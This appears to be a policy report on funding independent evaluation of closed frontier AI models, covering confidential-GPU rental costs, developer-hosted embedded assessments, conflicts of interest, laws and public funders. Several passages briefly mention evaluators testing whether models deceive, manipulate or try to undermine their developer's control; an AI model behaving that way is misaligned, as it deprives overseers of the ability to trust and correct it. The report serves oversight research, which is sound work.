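| Repeated runs | $1,300 | $40,800 | $139,200 |
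| Storage | $100 | $4,200 | $7,000 |
| Engineers | $40,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 |
| **Total** | **About $47,000** | **About $393,000** | **About $1.03 million** |

The retraining column is hypothetical, because it prices the nodes as if they could work together.

The storage figures are large because activations and saved training states take up a lot of space. A model with 60 layers and 7,000 numbers per layer produces about 840 KB of activations per token at 16 bits, so saving them for a million tokens takes about 840 GB. In the retraining study, each saved copy of the training state takes about 14 TB, so 50 TB holds three.

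The choice of provider hardly affects the cost of the small study. The planned month would cost about $2,000 on Verda's RTX PRO 6000 or $2,250 on Phala's H100, and choosing either would cut the $47,000 total by less than a tenth. A group that already employs a suitable engineer could run the study for a few thousand dollars in additional spending.

The team running the trillion-parameter study could save money by comparing providers. Phala charges $8.50 an hour for a B300 on monthly terms, less than Verda's $9.32 for a B200. Three planned months on eight of Phala's B300s would cost $148,900, about $14,000 less than the B200s in the table, and would give the team 840 GB more memory. The study is long enough to meet Phala's 30-day minimum. Verda's spot price is half its on-demand price and would save about $114,000 over the whole rental, but the team would have to tolerate interruptions.

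Work also runs more slowly in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33% to 38% in Pour Demain's demonstration on GLM-5.1, with interpretability tools attached. At that rate, a confidential node would need three months to do about 2.2 months of an ordinary node's work.

Most of that overhead arises because the tools require eager mode. Without them, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%. The team used vllm-lens, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. In another set of timings, apparently from a different model, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary mode with recorded graphs and 2.168 seconds in confidential mode with the library, almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping only the layers under study in eager mode and running the rest from recorded graphs, which they leave to future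 work. In a study that spends more than $200,000 on rent, a few weeks of an engineer's time on this might save more than it costs.

Many outside studies would be much shorter. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators often get little time with a model before its release. Renting eight B200s for a week costs about $12,500, so rent is unlikely to limit a study when the developer grants only a week of access.

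The budgets leave out the developer's own engineers, both sides' lawyers and any security review of the host. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days, across ten consultants, reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI on private user data. At the assumed $20,000 a month, or roughly $1,000 per working day, the same effort would cost $100,000, and consultancies probably charge more. Such a review would add about a quarter to the cost of the trillion-parameter study if a developer demanded it before sending weights to a new provider.

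Willison quotes a CNBC report that Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. CNBC got the figure from one unnamed source and could not verify it. If the figure is roughly right, a three-month outside study of a model this size would cost less than a tenth of that.

### What evaluators have run so far

Evaluators have so far run small closed models, or large models whose weights were already public.

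| Date | Participants | Model | Confidential hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenMined, Anthropic, UK AI Safety Institute | GPT-2, public | One H100 on Azure | Five-row test finished in 28 minutes, including approval |
| June 2026 | Pour Demain, Tinfoil | GLM-5.1, 744 billion parameters, public | Eight H200s | Interpretability tools ran with 33–38% overhead |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore AI Safety Institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed, size unpublished | One H100 on Google Cloud | Two sets of private prompts ran; the technical paper gives no scores |

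The 2026 dates are announcement dates. Other teams have tested parts of the process. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks in AWS Nitro Enclaves and published signed results for users to check. Phala measured the speed of GLM-5.2, a later model in the same family, at 8 bits on eight H200s in a TEE. Although Phala sells the service and tested only speed, the result is further evidence that one confidential Hopper node can serve a model of this size.

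The Gemini model must be far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the scenario, because Trask and colleagues loaded its uncompressed weights onto a GPU with 80 GB of memory. If Google stores each parameter in two bytes, the Gemini model has fewer than 40 billion parameters, and the scenario's model is at least 25 times as large.

The GLM-5.1 demonstration is much closer in size, with about three-quarters as many parameters. It also used eight H200s, whose memory a trillion parameters at 8 bits would nearly fill. Eight B200s or B300s would have enough memory to run the same tools on the larger model, but nobody has published the overhead of vllm-lens on those chips.

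OpenMined's event page *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives 5% to 7% extra time on a GLM-size model with 744 billion parameters, much less than the 33% to 38% given above. The lower range matches the measurement with recorded graphs and no interpretability tools. An evaluator running a benchmark can plan with the lower range, but one who wants to read activations should use the higher.

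Of the three, only the 2024 pilot has a published breakdown of how people spent their time. With everyone on one call, writing and approving the computation, running it and returning the results took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and delivering the results took only 71 seconds of that time.

Approval delays are expensive when a large machine sits idle. At Verda's rate, leaving eight B200s idle for the other 27 minutes costs about $33. The 15% allowance for idle time in the trillion-parameter budget would cover about 730 such delays. But the reviewers had very little to worry about with GPT-2 and five rows of public data. If approving each new experiment on a closed frontier model took a full day, the same allowance would cover only about 14 approvals. An interpretability team that changes its method every day would then spend most of its rental waiting.

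One way to avoid this is to approve a set of tools once, before the rental begins. Pour Demain's proposed system allows a few kinds of access, such as capturing activations and altering them to steer the model, and monitors what leaves the machine. A researcher could then change the prompts or the layer under study without a new code review, if the developer had agreed to that beforehand.

A method from the 2024 pilot would also save rent. Each side uploaded a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, and the researcher wrote the test against these mocks. A team could use mocks to debug its code on a cheap machine before starting the eight-GPU node.

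The 2026 pilot met the same obstacle. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review, rather than hardware speed, are now the main bottleneck. They name clusters of many confidential nodes as the next milestone because they expect frontier models to outgrow a single machine. OpenMined and Pour Demain have proposed a European pilot, and NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations.

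Machine time was a trivial part of the early pilots' cost. At $6.98 an hour, 28 minutes on an H100 costs about $3. Building the software cost far more. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* reproduces a funder's notice of a two-year, $10,943,400 grant to OpenMined for work on enclave evaluations of frontier models. The three-month study in the table would cost less than 4% of that grant, provided the team could reuse OpenMined's software.

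## When the AI developer pays or lends its own machines

An outside study of a frontier model costs much less if the developer lends the machines. Three months of work on a trillion-parameter model would cost an estimated $393,000, of which about $233,000 is rent and storage. The developer could cover that part by lending the team a node it already runs. The weights would stay inside the developer's cluster, so the study wouldn't need confidential hardware to protect them. But the company under examination would control the machines, and usually the terms of the examination too.

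### Four ways to carry the cost

Developers can give evaluators API credits, grants of money, paid contracts, or a place to work inside their own systems.

| Form of support | Who owns the machine | Who pays | What access results | Is confidential hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer waives the charge for using the model | Prompts and outputs, sometimes the model's reasoning | Only to hide the tests or prove which model ran |
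| Grant | Whichever provider the evaluator chooses | The developer gives the money and the evaluator spends it | None, unless the developer also agrees to supply the model | Yes, if closed weights go to an outside machine |
| Paid contract | Either side, or a cloud company | The developer pays for staff and perhaps machines | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on where the model runs |
| Work inside the developer's systems | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer covers machines; pay for staff varies | Up to internal records, training checkpoints and model internals | Only to hide the tests or prove which model ran |

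OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, API credits or both, and that this compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it.

Credits cost a developer little because it already has the machines. But they buy only what the API offers, so no amount of credit lets an evaluator read activations that the API doesn't return. OpenAI has agreed to retain no data from some assessments, which protects the evaluator's questions by a promise rather than by encryption.

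A grant could pay for eight of Verda's confidential B200s, but the developer would still have to agree to send its encrypted weights to Verda. That agreement is probably harder to get than the money.

Paid contracts can restrict what assessors publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, assessors need written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, which makes it difficult to find out how much compute earlier assessors received.

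Sometimes a developer gives outside assessors evidence but no machines. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it toward dangerous capabilities to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review the method and results because few organizations beyond the major labs had the infrastructure to repeat the work. The assessors' comments changed the final procedure, but the assessors could not run their own experiments at that scale.

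### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

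METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held around fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

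That much staff time costs about $130,000 at the $20,000 a month assumed for an engineer in the budgets above, and METR's donors paid for it. The study examined the company more than any one model's internals, so staff time and access to records mattered far more than GPUs. It is unclear whether METR's access at Anthropic includes a fixed allowance of GPU time for heavier experiments.

### OpenAI's four assessors

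OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute and provides devices, infrastructure and desks. Transluce doesn't say how much compute OpenAI is covering. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.

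OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce cannot publish anything about the internal-only models, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people are spending four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing and internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to give the team "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". It is unclear how much compute counts as needed and who decides.

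METR's assignment is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can sample saved versions of the model and design its own experiments, within the resources it and OpenAI agree on.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own software to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. Confidential hardware is supposed to make this kind of white-box study possible for outsiders, but OpenAI has arranged this one by giving Goodfire access.

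| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | Machines and compute | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks (August–October study) | Free tokens, equipment and workspace; GPU allowance unclear | None for that study | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; number of staff unclear | OpenAI covers compute and devices; amount not disclosed | None | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
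| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI supplies compute; amount unclear | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | "Agreed" resources; amount unclear | Unclear, though donations fund METR | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Goodfire's platform; compute terms unclear | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

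The missing compute figures matter most for Apollo, METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, because they run experiments on large models. A statement that the developer provided compute could mean ten GPU-hours or ten thousand.

An evaluator that borrows the developer's machines still has to pay its own staff. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they cost about $480,000 at the rate used above, which is more than the whole trillion-parameter study cost. An evaluator that declines the developer's money has to raise that sum elsewhere.

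### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes fairly close to requiring developers to provide resources for outside evaluation. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. They are excused from outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

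The code also calls for evaluation teams to have adequate computing budgets, time, staff and model access. Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may do this through an API, on their own premises, or on hardware they provide.

The code does not define "adequate" in GPU-hours, and "free" most naturally covers use of the model, not the evaluator's salaries or a server rented from another company. A developer could plausibly meet the access terms with API credits and a special version of the model. Signatories also set the criteria for choosing evaluators. The code therefore moves some costs to developers but gives evaluators no right to a neutral machine.

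California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires less. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new frontier model, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that fact.

New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure. As amended, it appears to let the state charge large developers for an office that oversees them. This levy would pay for officials, not for evaluators' machines.

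Companies have made promises that go further than these state laws, though such promises are useful only as long as the companies want to keep them. Anthropic writes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling that accord.

### Proposals for audit fees and levies

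California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to choose and pay an independent auditor every year from 2026.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for this kind of oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license private regulators and set the results they must achieve, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. A company could still choose a lenient regulator. The government could withdraw that regulator's license, but it would first have to recognize that the regulator was too lenient.

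A levy takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. The United States did something similar for financial audits with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditors and funded it with fees on listed companies. For AI, a public body could collect fees from frontier developers, choose the evaluators and pay them. Ten studies a year at $393,000 each would cost about $3.9 million, or less than $800,000 per developer if five shared the cost. Companies would probably object less to the amount than to letting a body they don't control decide who examines their models.

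### Why use the developer's machines at all

The developer creates the need for the study by building a model that could be dangerous and withholding the weights. It also profits from the model, so there is a reasonable argument that it should pay to have the model checked, as a factory pays to have its emissions measured.

The practical argument for using the developer's cluster is even stronger. Evaluators avoid the 33% to 38% slowdown that Pour Demain's team measured when running its interpretability tools in confidential mode. They don't need a security review of a new host or have to wait for a provider to find eight free GPUs. They can also do work that currently can't be done in confidential mode, such as fully retraining a trillion-parameter model.

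Developers also hold evidence that evaluators could not get by running a model on rented GPUs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, and that evaluators inside the company can study this under stronger security controls. An evaluator given only the weights in a confidential VM would not learn what happened during training or whether staff ignored a warning.

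For these reasons, a cooperative developer will usually find it easier to give evaluators access to its own machines than to send them its weights. If more developers give this access, outside researchers' demand for confidential GPUs could stay small even as the number of outside studies grows.

### The conflict of interest

A developer that pays for its own examination can choose a sympathetic examiner, and an examiner who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR and Transluce address the most obvious part of this problem by refusing payment, but METR discloses that AI companies have given it access and tokens. METR's funding update reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR is unlikely to depend on free tokens to survive.

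Access is harder to replace than money. If Anthropic ended its agreement, METR could keep paying its staff but could no longer do the same work. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team can meet the financial requirement, but it probably cannot fully meet the operational one while using the company's computers, offices and models.

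*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two organizations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. One part of the criticism has weakened since Gyges wrote in September, because Anthropic later announced that it would not veto METR's reports. The point about revocable access still holds, and two and a half full-time people is a small team for examining a company of Anthropic's size.

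OpenAI's agreements raise the question of who sets the limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to describe as an independent examiner. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't the same as checking the company on the public's behalf.

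### Would a ban on vetoes help?

Two METR reviews of Anthropic, published about two weeks apart, allow a rough comparison. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review was fairly light and relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written.

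METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

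Evaluators with deeper access see more of what a company wants to keep secret, so their reports may be more heavily redacted even under better terms. A developer that gives up its veto can no longer block a report's publication, but this does not let readers check the report's reasoning.

British members of Parliament ran into this limit when they asked Anthropic for the missing evidence. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Cotra (2026) had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Readers of the report have to trust METR, which in turn has to trust that Anthropic showed it the right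 things.

Smaller restrictions can also weaken a report. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI declines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it needs a fixed end date because an open-ended delay can become a veto in practice.

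Confidential hardware could help with part of the verification problem. If an evaluator ran a published test on a known version of a model, a signed result could show that the test ran, without revealing the weights. A second evaluator could then repeat the test. The hardware would have done little for METR's October study, which relied on interviews and company records.

### Would fixed compute or pooled fees help?

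Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if evaluators get too few resources. Apollo stands to benefit from generous terms, but the concern is reasonable because the published agreements don't specify resource amounts.

A fixed entitlement would set the evaluator's GPU-hours in the contract before the evaluator finds anything, so the developer could not reduce them after an awkward early result. Eight GPUs for three months come to 17,520 GPU-hours, or about 24,500 with the earlier allowances for idle time and repeated runs.

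Besides the number of hours, the contract would have to specify the type of GPU, the model version, the access to internals and the date by which the machines must be ready. An entitlement to 24,500 hours is of little use to an interpretability team that can use the model only through a chat window, or to any team that gets its hours after the release decision. The deadline could be the easiest term for a busy developer to break by accident, since its own training runs compete for the same GPUs.

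Developers could let evaluators take the entitlement as money to rent a confidential machine from a third company. Evaluators would have more privacy and could continue their work if relations with the developer soured. But there would again be rent to pay, the work would run more slowly, and someone would have to find a host that the developer trusts. A sensible compromise might be to use the developer's cluster by default and an outside machine for tests whose questions must stay secret.

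Pooled fees deal more directly with the choice of examiner, and a study from another field provides good evidence for them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other teams recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

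The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be attributed to the pool alone. The rechecks may have mattered as much, and it is much easier to recheck a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgment about whether a model is deceptive. Random assignment is also less useful for frontier models because so few organizations can evaluate them that a developer can get to know them all.

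AI developers have tried voluntary pooling on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with help from philanthropists. Its initial total of a little over $10 million would cover about 25 studies like the one costed above. Under a voluntary pool, an evaluator's pay doesn't depend on any one developer, but the companies can stop contributing, and the fund cannot make any of them give evaluators access to a model.

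Of these remedies, a levy combined with a legal right of access would best protect independence, because the developer would control neither the money nor the choice of examiner. It would require legislation beyond the laws described above. Until then, evaluators can ask for a stated amount of compute, a fixed limit on delays, and the right to publish every refusal, all of which would place little burden on the developer. Transluce already has much of this right to publish refusals at OpenAI, which other evaluators can cite as a precedent.

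## What governments, foundations and shared facilities could pay for

Several governments and foundations could afford the estimated $393,000 for a one-node study of a trillion-parameter model. Public research computers are a worse fit because most of their thousands of GPUs cannot run in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

An evaluator needs to know how much money or compute a source has, who may apply, whether the hardware supports confidential mode, and whether any developer has agreed to place closed weights there. No developer appears to have announced such an agreement for any of the public computers or grant programs below. The one published test on closed weights, the Gemini pilot, ran on Google's own cloud.

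### Public computers in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers free time on government and company computers. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF is now making it permanent and has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, this money pays for running and coordinating NAIRR, so it won't fund confidential-computing servers.

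*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the program's rules as of January. Applicants must work for an eligible organization physically based in the US and finish their projects within 12 months. Interpretability, security and trust are among the program's priorities. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, values a typical allocation at $30,000 to $500,000. The machine time in the one-node study would cost about $229,000, which is within that range.

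NAIRR's openness rule and slow approval process could cause trouble for a study of a closed model. Researchers must make their research products openly available, but publishing private test questions would ruin them, and a developer would not want raw activations released. An evaluator would have to agree with NAIRR beforehand on what counts as a research product. A decision can take three months, and getting onto the machine takes another one to three weeks, which is far too slow for someone with a week of access before a model's release. NAIRR promises a review within two weeks for projects on a newer track for short projects.

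The hardware is a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA's confidential mode began with the Hopper generation, which rules out NAIRR's many older A100 and V100 GPUs. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 Hopper GPUs at five sites. The 608 in Vista, a Texas supercomputer, and the 456 in DeltaAI, at the University of Illinois, are part of Grace Hopper chips, which combine a Hopper GPU with NVIDIA's Grace processor. Grace lacks the AMD or Intel protection that NVIDIA uses in attestation.

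That leaves 296 H100s at three sites. Running them in confidential mode would still require suitable processors, firmware and host software, and Dahan and colleagues do not list that mode as available on any of them.

Some public computers advertise a "secure enclave", but the phrase has a different meaning there than in confidential computing. OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) uses it for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's system for regulated data, which it describes as a framework of security protocols. NAIRR also offers a secure environment for analyzing federal statistics. Facilities like these control who can log in and what data can leave. Nothing in their descriptions suggests that they encrypt memory to keep their own administrators from reading it, so a developer would have to trust the staff.

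NAIRR's company partners may be more useful. Microsoft Azure, which rents a confidential H100, was contributing capacity in January, while Google Cloud and AWS had paused their contributions. If researchers can spend Azure's contribution on any Azure machine, a group could study a small closed model without paying rent. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* announces a gift of one million H100 hours. The trillion-parameter study would use about 24,500 GPU-hours, so the gift equals about 40 such studies. It is unclear whether Voltage Park's servers can run in confidential mode.

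NAIRR has approved at least one project that uses confidential computing. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes a collaboration with Indiana University to remove personal details from medical records inside trusted execution environments. The project is a useful precedent for getting such work through NAIRR's review, although it uses small models and doesn't involve an AI developer's secrets.

NSF's newest program could avoid the hardware problem if its recipients plan for it. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NSF will initially support ten regional hubs, which would get $10 million each if NSF split the money evenly. A hub that has not yet ordered its machines could require AMD or Intel processors and a tested confidential setup. This would probably be much cheaper than converting a supercomputer already in use.

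### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has plenty of GPU time but, as far as NVIDIA's documentation shows, no way to use it confidentially. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide, puts investment in its two original clusters at about £350 million by 2030. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs, which cannot use NVIDIA's confidential mode. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips. The extension of that mode to Grace processors, which Sina reported in October, did not include Grace Hopper.

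The government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. It closed on July 17, according to *AI Research Resource* (2026). The full 8 million GPU-hours would be enough machine time for more than 300 studies of trillion-parameter models.

A single study of that kind would have been too small for the call, because 24,500 GPU-hours is only about half the minimum award. It is also too big for the "Gateway" route, which offers UK-based researchers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Other AIRR routes might cover a study of this size, though the Grace Hopper problem would remain on Isambard-AI.

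Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities* reports that the government has funded a twentyfold expansion of AIRR's capacity. The new machines could be more suitable for this kind of research. Even one server with the right processor and a tested confidential setup would help more than another million hours on Isambard-AI.

### Government evaluators

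The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, could easily afford a one-node study. DSIT (2025), AISI's parent department, planned a budget of £60 million a year for it from 2026/27 to 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, without saying over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. At that exchange rate, a $393,000 study would cost about 0.5% of AISI's planned annual budget before the increase.

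McCann-Sayles and Verma write that frontier developers sometimes give AISI, its US counterpart and METR more privileged access than the public gets, though that access varies and can be insufficient. The main benefit of confidential hardware for AISI may therefore be keeping its own tests secret. Isaac and colleagues consider secrecy especially important for cybersecurity tests and tests run by government bodies.

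The Treasury's October package also includes an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in model credits. That is more than the extra money for AISI, but credits pay for using a model. A lab that wanted to examine a model's internals would need a separate agreement.

AISI is also part of the government project that comes closest to a facility for closed weights. *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, announces a joint research program between AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect AI systems from threats that include the theft of model weights. So far the call does not promise a machine that outside evaluators could book.

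Outside researchers can also apply to AISI for money. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund that awards up to £200,000 (about $268,000) per project. The maximum award would cover rent and storage for the one-node study and leave about $35,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the engineers. The fund predates the October package, and it is unclear how much of it is left.

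The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. Under US law, a federal agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but not money.

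NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, and a standard could help evaluators more than a grant would. If CAISI published a server configuration it considered safe for closed weights, an evaluator could show a developer that a host met it. Each evaluator and developer now have to work out between themselves what is safe enough.

### Foundations and research credits

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has already paid for much of the software. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, lists a $10.9 million award to OpenMined. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving's support over several years with taking the work from early prototypes to the Gemini pilot.

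Coefficient Giving's university grants can be about as large as the cost of the one-node study. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a project to improve the safety of AI systems that act on a user's behalf. However, university grants usually go mostly to salaries, and a team that budgeted that way would struggle to find $229,000 for rent.

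Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, may be a better match. Its 2026 interpretability program offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behavior in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Schmidt Sciences & Coefficient Giving*. Methods that work on a model's internals are an obvious approach, so a trial of them on a closed model would fit the topic well. Applications closed in May.

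An evaluator could also apply to the AI Safety Fund but couldn't count on a grant. The fund selected one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Research credits from cloud companies are much smaller but can still pay for useful work. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* lists up to $5,000 from Google for faculty, postdoctoral researchers and researchers at nonprofit labs, and $1,000 for PhD students. At Google's flex-start price of $5.30 an hour, $5,000 buys about 940 hours on one confidential H100, assuming the credits apply to that machine. That is more than the month of machine time in the small-model budget. A student's $1,000 would last about eight days. The credits don't help with a large model, because Google doesn't rent eight confidential GPUs as one machine.

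NVIDIA's academic program gives hardware as well as GPU time. A donated server would be more useful than credits to a group that already has a secure place to put it.

The table compares the main sources. Grants and evaluators' budgets can in principle pay for any machine on the market, so their entries in the third column are "Can rent".

| Source | Money or compute | Confidential mode | Who may apply |
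|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Typically $30,000–$500,000 of computer time | Not on Grace Hopper or older GPUs; unconfirmed on 296 H100s; possible through Azure | US-based researchers |
| AIRR | Up to 8 million GPU-hours in the 2026 call | No documented way on Isambard-AI or Dawn | UK researchers; the large call has closed |
| AISI | £60 million a year, plus £120 million | Can rent | Outside projects could seek up to £200,000 |
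| CAISI | Not published for this work | Under study with OpenMined | No open call |
| Coefficient Giving | $412,500 in one university grant; $10.9 million to OpenMined | Can rent | Researchers and organizations |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000–$1 million per interpretability award | Can rent | Researchers; the 2026 round has closed |
| AI Safety Fund | A little over $10 million in total | Can rent | Competitive calls |
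| Google research credits | Up to $5,000 | One GPU | Academics and nonprofit lab researchers |

The table omits Europe's public AI Factories. OpenMined counts 19 selected sites, but it is unclear whether any of them can run confidential mode.

### When money is short and when machines are

A group with a $400,000 grant can rent eight confidential GPUs from Verda if a machine is free. A group with 100,000 hours on Isambard-AI has more compute than the same study needs but can't use it, and more hours wouldn't help, because the group can't rent a machine elsewhere with its allocation.

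When a government says it has provided compute for AI safety research, the number of GPU-hours is a good measure of its support for studies of open models. Support for studies of closed models on neutral hardware is better measured by the number of confidential nodes that evaluators can book and the number of developers who will send weights to those nodes. Both numbers seem to be zero for the public computers described here.

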